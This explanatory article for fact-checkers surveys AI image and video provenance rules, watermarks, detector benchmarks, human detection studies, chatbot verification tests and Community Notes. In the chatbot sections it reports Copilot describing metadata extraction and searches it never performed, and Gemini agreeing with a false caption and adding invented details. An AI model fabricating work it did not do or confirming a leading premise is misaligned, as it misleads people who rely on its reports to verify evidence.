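The European Union now requires AI companies to add marks that software can read to generated or manipulated images, video, sound and text. The rule, in Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

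The Act separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, to label deepfakes visibly. The Commission's guidance excludes personal, non-professional use, such as making deepfakes in a personal capacity and sharing them on social media. EBU Spotlight was therefore wrong to say that all AI-generated or modified content must now be labelled. An earlier draft of the guidance was stricter. Conventus Law reported that under the draft, someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies couldn't have relied on the personal-use exception. The draft also said that platforms that only distribute AI content are not deployers.

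Many of the posts that fact-checkers examine may therefore lawfully lack a visible label. Even if the user has no duty to label the output, the company that made the generator still has to mark it. The company's duty is more useful to fact-checkers because they can test for the mark without trusting the person who posted the image.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. It had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The published list doesn't include Midjourney or the company behind Grok, whose marks appeared on four of the Full Fact items. They have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

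The law doesn't make an unmarked image trustworthy. Content generated before August needs no label, and a forger can use an old program or one from a developer that ignores the rules. It is too early to know how many companies comply or how many of their marks survive posting to social media, because the deadline for existing systems passed only in December.

### When a real photo carries an AI mark

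AI tools can also watermark photos they edit, so a watermarked picture may still show a real event. For example, a witness might photograph a fire and use an AI tool to remove a parked car from the foreground, and the tool might add a watermark to the edited file. A fact-checker who took the watermark as proof that AI generated the whole scene would wrongly conclude that nobody had photographed a fire.

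European law partly allows for this by exempting standard editing. According to Covington's summary of the draft guidelines, reducing noise or slightly adjusting colour needed no mark, but removing an object, altering a face or colourising a black-and-white picture did. A genuine wartime photo colourised with AI would therefore need a mark. A company can still choose to mark every image its tool produces, including those with exempt edits.

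Fact-checkers can use Content Credentials, if they survive, to tell an edited photo from a generated one. In a Google demonstration that Beebom Gadgets (2026) describes, Gemini labeled a picture as taken with a Pixel phone and later edited with generative AI. Without these credentials, a fact-checker has to find the original photo for comparison or ask the person who took it.

Young and colleagues warn that people could cause such confusion deliberately through "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. Someone embarrassed by a genuine photo could want to mark it as AI-generated, which would make a technical test appear to support the false claim that it is fake. Someone spreading a fake could want to give it a reassuring record of its origin.

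The risk is a reason to treat marks as evidence about the history of one copy of a file. If a damaging photo carries an AI watermark, fact-checkers can look for an earlier, sharper copy without the watermark, and for another person's recording of the same scene. They can also compare the marks with each other. If the signed record describes an unedited camera photo but the pixels contain an AI watermark, at least one of the two marks is misleading or incomplete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats such a mismatch as a reason to investigate further.

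### Why news photos often arrive without credentials

Content Credentials would help fact-checkers most if genuine news photos routinely carried them, but few reach the public with them intact. Schellmann and colleagues describe one news organisation's attempt to preserve these records from camera to reader. The software that brought photos into its system deleted them until the organisation persuaded the supplier to fix the problem. When the supplier of its photo archive moved to a cloud service, staff thought the new system was deleting them too, and had to test everything again to find that it wasn't.

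The organisation can now keep the manifests intact for internal use, but its publishing system still doesn't support them, so it removes them before the photos appear online. A reader who downloads one of these photos has no signed record to check and must trust the organisation about where the photo came from.

Another long-established news organisation decided not to join C2PA. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that one participant in the June 2026 Princeton workshop explained that the organisation's credibility already came from its name, and that a second mark of trust might weaken it. The argument makes some sense for photos on the organisation's website, where readers can see who published them. It is less convincing for a photo that has spread without its caption or logo, since readers may no longer know who published it.

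Social media platforms remove many of the credentials that survive publication. Verification specialists have long asked them to keep metadata attached, but Schellmann and colleagues note that social media companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to. Fact-checkers can sometimes get around this by asking the photographer for the original file.

The records can also put people in danger. A manifest may contain when and where a picture was taken and details of the camera, which could help a government track a reporter or identify an anonymous source. News organisations therefore give some photographers in hostile places cameras that don't support the standard. Their pictures appear without credentials beside signed pictures from safer assignments.

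A missing record is therefore almost no evidence that a photo is fake. If 2% of genuine photos reached a fact-checker with valid camera credentials and no fakes did, finding no credentials would reduce a 50% chance that a photo is genuine to 49.5%. The 2% figure is invented, but generous for viral posts. Even that small reduction would be unjustified for a photo from a country where police search reporters' phones and cameras, because a careful photographer there has good reason to leave the credentials off.

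## Examining the image by eye and with AI detectors

If a file has no watermark or signed record, a fact-checker can still look for visible errors in the image and then run a detector, which is software that estimates from the content whether AI made or altered an image. Both methods can expose a fake, but they provide only weak evidence that an image is genuine.

### Errors that generators make

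Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. In training, they learn what skin, shadows and shop signs usually look like, but nothing in the process makes them count fingers or calculate where a shadow should fall. They can therefore produce an impossible scene even when every small patch of the picture looks right.

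Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sorted the errors in AI-generated pictures of people into five kinds. Ordinary photography can produce something similar to each.

| Kind of error | Typical signs | Innocent causes in a real photo |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Extra or merged fingers, misaligned eyes | Motion blur, or another person's hand partly in view |
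| Style | Waxy skin, glossy textures, film-like lighting | Beauty filters, noise reduction, studio lights |
| Function | Straps that lead nowhere, meaningless lettering | Compression, low resolution, unfamiliar equipment |
| Physics | Shadows or reflections that don't fit the scene | Several light sources, uneven ground, curved glass |
| Society and culture | Dress or behaviour that doesn't suit the occasion | A strange event that really happened |

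Distorted hands and garbled text are rarer in AI-generated images now than in 2023. Factual errors, such as the wrong clothes in the Maduro picture, are likely to keep appearing for longer.

In video, an error may last for only a few frames. Li, Jiang and colleagues note in *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) that video generators can leave unnatural blur, warped shapes and illogical textures in individual frames. Stepping through a clip slowly makes these flaws easier to see, especially when one person or object passes behind another.

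### Genuine pictures that look generated

Compression is probably the most common reason a real picture looks fake. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and discards some fine detail from each, so the eyes on distant faces can disappear and lettering can look garbled. Video usually loses more detail, because a moving camera blurs the scene and platforms often compress a clip again when someone reposts it.

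Portrait mode on a phone blurs the background in software. The phone estimates where the person ends, and it often makes mistakes around hair, glasses and spread fingers. An ear may fade into the wall behind it, much as objects merge in generated pictures. Night modes combine several exposures, so someone who moves between them can appear to have a faint extra arm. Even in a single exposure, a waving hand can leave several edges that look like extra fingers.

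A sharper copy or the neighbouring frames will often show whether an oddity comes from AI or from poor image quality. Blurred lettering in a real photo should become readable in a better copy, while lettering that was meaningless to begin with will not. An extra finger that appears only while a hand moves quickly is probably blur. Detectors can't reliably resolve such doubts, since one gave a false AI score to a genuine video in which a hand seemed to have six fingers.

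### How well people tell real from generated

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. People's accuracy averaged about 56%, not reliably better than guessing. That result is now out of date because all the fakes came from generators that existed by 2024.

More recent tests have produced very different scores, and they used different material. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) showed people real portraits and ones from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used Midjourney pictures deliberately chosen to be difficult. For video, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) used clips of film scenes, historical subjects and the environment, while *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used silent clips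 of everyday scenes, including some from Sora 2 and Veo 3. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave nine generators the first frame of real crisis footage and had each generate what happened next.

| Study | Participants | Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | 50,444 | Pictures of people | About 75% |
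| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits | 85% |
| Pavão | 165 | Difficult pictures | 54% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Video clips | About 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Everyday video | 62% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | Crisis video | 60% of AI clips, 72% of real clips |

Much of the variation probably comes from how the researchers chose the fakes. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 pictures, kept 450 that didn't look fake at first glance, and found that this kind of selection affected accuracy. A forger can also make many pictures and post only the best, so the 85% accuracy for portraits is probably too high for viral fakes. In the Kamali study, participants using phones scored nearly four percentage points lower than those using computers.

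Knowing a face well may not help people spot an AI-generated image of it. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* describes an experiment with celebrities that reached the conclusion in its title. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT can imitate the most famous people best because its training data contains more pictures of them. If so, leading politicians are among the easiest people to fake convincingly.

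The test with crisis clips is the closest of these to a fact-checker's work. Reviewers correctly identified only 41% of clips from the generator Seedance 2.0 and 45% of those from Kling. Overall, they judged AI clips to be AI-generated 60% of the time and real clips 23% of the time, so that verdict was about 2.6 times as likely for an AI clip as for a real one. If a clip started with a 24% chance of being AI-generated, one reviewer's verdict would raise that to only about 46%.

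People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% of the videos right but were 62% certain of their answers on average. The most accurate quarter got 82% right and were only slightly more certain, at 67%. People who rated their own AI literacy highly performed better, but they also overestimated their ability by a larger margin.

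### Whether short training helps

Short lessons seem to produce modest gains in telling synthetic faces from real ones. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports an experiment with 184 people in which those who had a short lesson scored 2.8 percentage points higher than those who didn't. They became better at spotting synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones, which may be partly because they learned to answer "fake" more often. A fact-checker who did the same would catch more fakes but also reject more genuine evidence.

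In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) taught people about rendering errors. They tested super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, alongside people with ordinary ability. The super-recognisers were better at spotting synthetic faces. However, the faces came from an older type of generator, so some of the errors taught may already be out of date.

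In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined results from many studies. They found an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection, but warned against reading much practical value into that figure. Training is more useful if it teaches people where to look and what besides AI could explain an oddity, because they can then check a specific error instead of relying on an impression.

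### How detectors work

Developers train a visual detector by showing a neural network many pictures labeled real or AI-generated. The network learns which features distinguish the two and gives each new picture a score from 0 to 1. Many detectors flag a picture as AI-generated if the score exceeds 0.5.

Some of the features are too faint for a person to see. Many generators work on a small, compressed version of a picture and enlarge it at the end, which can leave a pattern in the pixels. The simplest way to enlarge a row of pixels is to repeat each one, which might give brightness values of 100, 100, 140, 140, 120 and 120. The differences between neighbours are 0, 40, 0, −20 and 0, so every other difference is zero. A row from a camera might have differences of 5, 28, 11, −15 and −8, with no such pattern. Real generators enlarge pictures more smoothly, which leaves a much weaker pattern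 that a neural network has to learn from examples.

Frequency analysis is another way to find such patterns. It treats a picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail that alternates from one pixel to the next. A regular pattern left by enlargement shows up as extra strength at particular frequencies, even if it is invisible in the picture. But compression and resizing remove the finest detail first, and often the pattern with it.

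Image detectors can be less accurate on video frames, which is one reason to be wary of using them to check video. When Li and colleagues tested a detector called B-Free, its average accuracy was 91% on image collections and 71% on video collections. Another detector, NPR, dropped from 80% to 52%, which is close to guessing. The researchers then trained their own detector on both images and video frames, and it averaged 90% on the video collections.

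Multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, can also judge whether a scene makes sense. Some developers train them specifically to detect fakes, but general-purpose models such as Gemini and GPT can attempt the task too. One fake picture showed the Hollywood sign burning during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Kimi, a general-purpose model, rejected it partly because the real sign had not burned. A GPT model accepted it because the light and terrain looked consistent with a real fire.

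These models also explain their answers, but a correct answer can come with a wrong explanation. *Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that models reported in videos with errors that people had marked. On one collection, a specialist model called VideoVeritas averaged 91% accuracy across real and AI videos, but only about 5% of the errors it reported matched any that people had marked. A fact-checker who repeated its explanation could report an error that isn't in the video.

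### A test on pictures that really circulated

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested detectors on the kind of pictures that fact-checkers handle. The team collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, many from fact-checking sites such as Lead Stories, Snopes and AFP. Each had documented evidence of AI use, such as an admission by its maker, the original photo or a published investigation. The researchers didn't use detectors to choose the images; doing so would have favoured ones that detectors could already catch. They added 638 real photographs of similar subjects.

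The tests covered 24 configurations, each a version or setting of a detector or model. Recall is the share of AI images that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of real photographs it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy gives AI images and real photographs equal weight, so random guessing scores 50%.

balanced accuracy = (recall + 100% − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

| Type of detector | Configurations | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate | Mean balanced accuracy |
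|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Forensic specialist models | 6 | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose models | 8 | 52% | 6% | 73% |

The best configuration, Gemini-3.8-Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 79%, followed by Kimi-K3 with 77%. Every visual detector did worse on this test than it had on average across eight earlier test collections. PE-518, which the researchers trained themselves, fell from 95% to 61%. Adjusting its threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because its scores barely ranked AI images above real ones.

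For 222 of the AI images (37%), at least three-quarters of the detector configurations answered "real". If the detectors had missed images independently, the figure would have been about 12%. They tend to miss the same fakes, so agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems.

Different types of detector catch some of each other's misses. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors missed. Treating a picture as fake whenever either a visual detector or a general-purpose model flagged it typically raised recall by 9.4 percentage points, but also raised the false-positive rate by 9.0. Fewer than half of these pairs had better balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

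General-purpose models benefited from clues outside the picture. Cropping 126 AI images from their original posts to the picture alone lowered the general-purpose models' mean recall by 12.8 points but raised the visual detectors' by 5. The general-purpose models' recall fell most when cropping removed both a sign of AI, such as a visible watermark, and text describing the claim. GPT rejected one picture of a train because of its Sora watermark, but accepted it as plausible news footage once the watermark was gone.

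A fact-checker who inspects a post and then runs it through an AI model can count the same evidence twice. If they have already seen a Sora watermark, they learn almost nothing new when the model flags the post because of that watermark. Testing the picture without the surrounding post gives a more independent result.

Some of these images and their fact checks were online before the test, so they may have been in the general-purpose models' training data. That would give the models an advantage they would lack with a new fake. The real photographs were also unusually clean, with about nine in ten coming from five news organisations. False alarms could be more common on compressed pictures from witnesses' phones.

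### Why detectors miss local edits

The benchmark pairs 20 AI-edited images with the original photographs. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most configurations accepted both versions as real. In one case, reported by China's Dazhong News, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photo of a shopfront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 configurations correctly told the two versions of that photo apart.

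Most of an edited picture can still come from the camera, so traces from the camera may outweigh those from AI. Detectors also discard much of the picture before examining it. DRCT, a visual detector, analyses only a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre, about 5% of a 1,200 by 800 picture, so it can't detect a change to a badge near the edge. PE-518 shrinks the whole picture to 518 by 518 pixels, which reduces a badge 100 pixels wide in a photo 4,000 pixels wide to 13 pixels.

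Knowledge of the world doesn't always help either, because a small edit may show something plausible. When someone added luxury clothing and logos to a press photo of Australian ministers, 22 of the 24 configurations classified the image as real. Twenty did the same when someone inserted a bus into a real scene on a Mumbai flyover, and 23 did so for an AI-enhanced picture in which the AI had invented clear facial and clothing details from blurry footage.

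B-Free gave the edited version a higher score than the original in 13 of the 20 pairs, but it classified both pictures correctly in only four, so a slightly higher score is not enough to identify the edit. A fact-checker who finds the original doesn't need a detector, because comparing the two versions will reveal the change.

### How much a detector result should change one's mind

A fact-checker can use recall and the false-positive rate to work out what a result means. Suppose a picture has a 24% chance of involving AI before the check, as in the watermark example. Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged 60% of the AI images and 1.57% of the real photographs.

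chance of AI after a flag = (0.24 × 0.60) ÷ (0.24 × 0.60 + 0.76 × 0.0157) ≈ 92%

If Gemini doesn't flag the picture, the calculation uses the 40% of AI images it missed and the 98.43% of real photographs it accepted.

chance of AI after no flag = (0.24 × 0.40) ÷ (0.24 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.9843) ≈ 11%

The same calculation gives very different results for other detectors.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Chance of AI if flagged | Chance of AI if not flagged |
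|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.57% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.72% | 88% | 16% |
| PE-518 | 22.83% | 1.72% | 81% | 20% |
| DRCT | 29.67% | 14.11% | 40% | 21% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.53% | 30% | 17% |
| PGC | 15.5% | 14.58% | 25% | 24% |

A "real" verdict from DRCT lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated only from 24% to 21%, and even after a "fake" verdict, the image is still probably real. FakeVLM caught the largest share of AI images, but it also flagged about half the real photographs, so a flag from it is weak evidence. PGC's results are almost useless. PE-518 missed more than three-quarters of the fakes, but it rarely flagged real photographs, so its flags are fairly informative.

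A flag from Gemini is weaker evidence when fewer of the photos involve AI. In a collection of ordinary press photos where only 1% do, a flag would raise the chance that a photo involves AI to just 28%, so most of the flagged photos would be real. A higher false-positive rate would also weaken the evidence. If Gemini wrongly flagged 5% of heavily compressed phone pictures (an invented rate), a flag would raise the chance from 24% to 79% instead of 92%.

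These results come from a controlled test with fixed instructions, so they don't directly describe how accurately chatbots answer people's questions in everyday use.

### Detectors for video

Detectors do worse on crisis footage. Liang and colleagues tested seven visual detectors on 1,830 real clips and 16,056 AI clips based on them. They measured how often a detector gave an AI clip a higher score than a real one, which would happen half the time by chance. The seven detectors had achieved between 68% and 99% in published tests on other videos. On the crisis clips, their combined average ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real videos, the detectors caught on average fewer than 8% of the fakes from any generator.

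The best general-purpose model in that test, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, had a balanced accuracy of about 63%. GPT-5.5 labeled almost everything "real" and caught less than 5% of the fakes. Newer models may do better, but a high score on one set of videos is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on their own collection, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 51% and the newer Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 88%. On a different collection, Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 67%.

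Detectors often fail on videos from unfamiliar generators. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 33 detectors in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, by default training them on videos from the generator Open-Sora. One detector, I3D, always gave new Open-Sora videos higher fake scores than real videos, but it did slightly worse than chance on videos from AnimateDiff. A company's claim of 99% accuracy may therefore apply only to the generators used to train its detector, and a forger can choose a different one.

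A detector can also learn a shortcut unrelated to the picture. Skyra, a specialist model that receives the time of each frame, was trained on data in which a length of exactly five seconds correlated with whether a video was real or fake. It caught 34% of the fakes from one generator when their lengths varied but 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and kept the pictures the same, Skyra's advantage on clips that ended at exactly five seconds almost disappeared, and its overall balanced accuracy fell from 69% to 54%.

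Reposting makes detection harder still. The researchers simulated reposting by compressing clips again, halving their width and height, reducing them to eight frames a second and adding an imitation news badge. The average recall of the five specialist configurations fell from 46% to 1.4%. Adding only the badge to the recompressed clips cut recall from 30% to 14%. A verdict of "real" on a low-quality copy is therefore almost no evidence that a camera recorded the event.

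### Using detector scores in a fact check

An AI detector scores pictures on its own scale, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a picture has a 90% chance of being AI-generated. The score's meaning depends on how often real and fake pictures of that kind get similar scores. A journalist who publishes "90% AI" without that information invites readers to mistake the score for a probability. It would be more informative to report which detector they used, which copy of the picture they tested, and how often the detector flags real pictures as AI-generated.

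Fact-checkers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate themselves by testing it on genuine photos compressed in a similar way to the suspect one. If it flags several of them, they should give little weight to its result on the suspect photo. A small test with no false positives is only mildly reassuring, because a detector with a 10% false-positive rate still has about a 12% chance of passing 20 out of 20 real photos.

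It also helps to ask why an image was flagged. A visible fault that a second person can find in the best available copy is stronger evidence than an unexplained score from a tool. If a model flags a building's layout, a fact-checker can compare the building with a map.

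## Asking chatbots and crowds whether footage is real

Many people who doubt a video ask a chatbot whether it is real or look for a correction from other users, while few compare the street it shows with a map or run it through several detectors. On X, users can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, in a reply to any post. They can also write and rate Community Notes, short corrections that X displays under misleading posts.

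In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled 47,899 replies from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to check a post. Of the questions Grok answered, 90% were about whether a claim was true and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. A chatbot can't verify a claim by examining the picture alone.

### What a chatbot does with an image

Unlike reverse image search engines, chatbots often search for a photo using words. In August 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten press photos and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* explains that most of the models seemed to describe the scene, turn the description into search terms, and refine the search until they had an answer.

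Asking a chatbot sometimes works. In a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity picked out a Spanish-style number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water. It then searched for matching floods and correctly named the place, date and photographer. Grok picked out many of the same details but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the flood in Venice.

Chatbots can also confuse scenes that fit the same description. One version of ChatGPT confused a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine because both had partly collapsed ceilings. In June 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly told NPR (2025) that an image did not come from the war between Israel and Iran, but then attributed it to other military operations.

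Some chatbots treat a failed search as evidence that an image is fake. GPT-5 found no copy of a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza and concluded that AI had made it, reasoning that news agencies would have published such a striking scene. But the press had published it. The instructions for *EviScene* guard against a related mistake by telling the model that a text search doesn't upload the image.

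A chatbot's answer can include made-up checks. Copilot described extracting metadata from a screenshot that contained none, searching three image engines and analysing the shadows. It credited the photo to "John Smith" and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, but the photo showed an earthquake in Myanmar.

Whether a chatbot checks for a watermark depends on the product and sometimes on the question. AFP (2025) found in November that Gemini and Copilot had both called a protest image genuine, although Gemini had generated it. Tuquero advises users to ask Gemini specifically whether an image contains a SynthID watermark. Even a correctly detected watermark can mislead. A photo of US representative Ro Khanna watching football carried an AI watermark because someone had digitally blurred parts of it for privacy, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was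 Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026).

### The WITNESS tests

WITNESS, the human rights organisation whose specialists examined the Tajrish video, tried to mislead chatbots with generated and altered images. The Reuters Institute article gives an exact date for only one of these tests, 11 October 2025, but judging by the image generators used, the others probably took place around the same time.

ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted a generated "CCTV" image of Times Square as genuine, and cited the Coca-Cola billboard and a well-known staircase as evidence. These details showed only that the generator could imitate a famous place. ChatGPT also suggested two real border crossings as the location of a generated video labeled "CCTV – Gaza Border".

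In another test, WITNESS altered a photo of a flood rescue in Spain. It added a street sign in Arabic, put some people in military clothing and removed the words "Guardia Civil" from a rescuer's jacket. Gemini then misidentified the scene as a rescue after the September 2023 earthquake in Morocco. ChatGPT didn't name a country but offered to search Arabic-language reports, which would have led a user away from the original.

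The wording of a question can also change the answer. Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when WITNESS asked about it neutrally. When the question said the photo reportedly showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and added invented details. If a chatbot will confirm a caption whether or not it is true, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence for the caption. It is safer to ask where a photo was taken without mentioning the caption.

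A false date in the picture can have the same effect. Gemini accepted the October 2025 timestamp on the altered photo of the shopping mall in Kut, and said the shadows and street activity fitted the time shown. It mentioned the July fire only when WITNESS asked whether the photo showed the building's current condition.

WITNESS chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often chatbots fail. But similar errors have occurred outside tests. In early 2025, Grok and Google Lens treated AI-generated imagery of a supposed train attack as real and supplied details of routes and stations. During the Los Angeles protests that June, Grok misidentified real photos of National Guard troops sleeping on floors as images from the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the photos, so a reverse image search would have corrected the mistake.

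### How often chatbots get it wrong

In the Tow Center test, only 14 of 280 answers (5%) gave the correct place, date and photographer. That was a demanding standard, and the chatbots did better on location alone. GPT-5, the newest model, got all three right just over a quarter of the time. All seven chatbots also called at least one of the ten genuine photos AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six.

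For NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested chatbots on fake videos in *AI Fools Itself*. They made 20 videos with OpenAI's Sora and used a free tool to remove the visible watermark. They then asked the chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each version.

| Chatbot, January 2026 | Failures without the visible watermark | Failures with it |
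|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures, so a failure did not necessarily mean that a chatbot had called a fake video real. If all of Grok's failures were "real" verdicts, and it also accepted every genuine video, such a verdict would raise the chance that a video was genuine from 50% to only 51%. NewsGuard included no genuine videos in its test, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score.

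The watermark result suggests the chatbots relied heavily on the logo, and Grok once mistook it for the name of a broadcaster, "Sora News". OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests. Gemini recognised all five images NewsGuard gave it from Google's own generator, even without their visible watermarks.

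In a newer trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about circulating claims just before publishing its own checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, mostly about images and video. For example, Grok and one version of Gemini accepted that a clip of Spanish football fans showed a protest in Albania. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

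The companies also disputed the method. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used a developer channel instead of the ordinary app, and sent links to posts instead of the files. A model that can't open a link may have to guess from the question, although a reliable checker would say it couldn't open the link. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, when Gemini could already find published fact checks. Several chatbots corrected their answers once Full Fact published, including all those that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window. Two versions of Gemini still called a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, real.

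Chatbots seem to do better once reliable reports exist. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots tested by NPR and NewsGuard mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. Wack and Warren also cite a study of 188 posts in which Grok's verdicts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). These results count against dismissing chatbots entirely, but they mainly concern claims in general, not new footage that nobody has investigated.

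### Using chatbots to find leads

Chatbots are more useful for suggesting what to check. In the Tow Center test, most could read out-of-focus signs in a photo of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. They can also translate speech or writing, but someone who knows the language should check important passages. In Full Fact's trial, Grok and one version of Gemini mistook a Bengali-language campaign video for an election victory celebration.

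Chatbots can also suggest locations for a picture that has no earlier copy online. In August 2025, Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* compared models on 20 unpublished holiday photos, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, an older model that OpenAI had just withdrawn, so a newer version isn't always better at this task.

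One photo showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel among dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Only AI Mode identified the town correctly. Many older models suggested Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, while two versions of GPT-5 chose France. A person could have ruled out Scheveningen with a map, because its wheel stands on a pier, but that suggestion would still have been useful because it put the search in the right country.

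In April 2025, Bellingcat founder Eliot Higgins compared using these models to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). The work goes faster, but someone still has to check the result.

WITNESS objects that chatbot answers can't be reproduced. Open-source investigators publish their steps so that others can repeat them. A chatbot may answer differently when the wording, date or model changes, and once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat checks made with it. The Tow Center found that some models called a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real, or the reverse.

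This is a strong objection to publishing a chatbot's verdict as evidence. It matters less when the chatbot only supplies a lead, because the fact-checker can publish the map comparison or earlier copy it led to, which anyone can check. Leads can still waste time or bias a search, as the Arabic sign did. Investigators also risk exposing a source if they upload confidential footage to a company that may store it.

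### How a Community Note comes to be shown

Anyone who meets X's requirements can propose a note on a post. The form asks why the post is misleading, and one of the options is that it contains "a digitally altered photo or video", as *Request a Note* (2025) shows. Other contributors rate the note, and an algorithm looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it fits this equation to everyone's ratings:

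rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from how they rated other notes, since nobody enters their politics. Suppose everyone rates equally generously, and 90 people on one side all approve a note while 10 on the other all reject it. A simple vote would give the note 90%, but the algorithm attributes the split to viewpoint and puts the note's helpfulness halfway between the two sides, at 50%. A note that 80% of each side approve would score higher, at 80%. X displays a note only if its helpfulness is high enough, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

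Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one program wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. The researchers run Community Notes and built the program, so they were evaluating their own work. Ratings from human contributors still determine which notes appear.

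Before the program submits a note on a post with media, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. If the note says a picture is old or out of context, a source must show exactly the same picture. That rule would reject the match between the Moroccan and Ukrainian kitchens.

### What notes achieve against false footage

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied more than 150,000 notes written between 2021 and January 2026 about images and videos. It classified 60% of the images and 76% of the videos as miscaptioned, and 16% and 13% as AI-generated. This supports the estimate that miscaptioned footage is still more common than AI-generated footage, although AI's share was growing.

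The first note on an AI video typically appeared 11.3 hours after the post, compared with 9.1 hours for a miscaptioned one, but contributors reached agreement more often on AI videos (36%) than on miscaptioned ones (30%). Contributors can still agree on a note that is wrong. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found 97% of the notes it examined entirely accurate, but those notes concerned COVID-19 and vaccines, and checking a medical statement differs from checking where someone filmed a clip.

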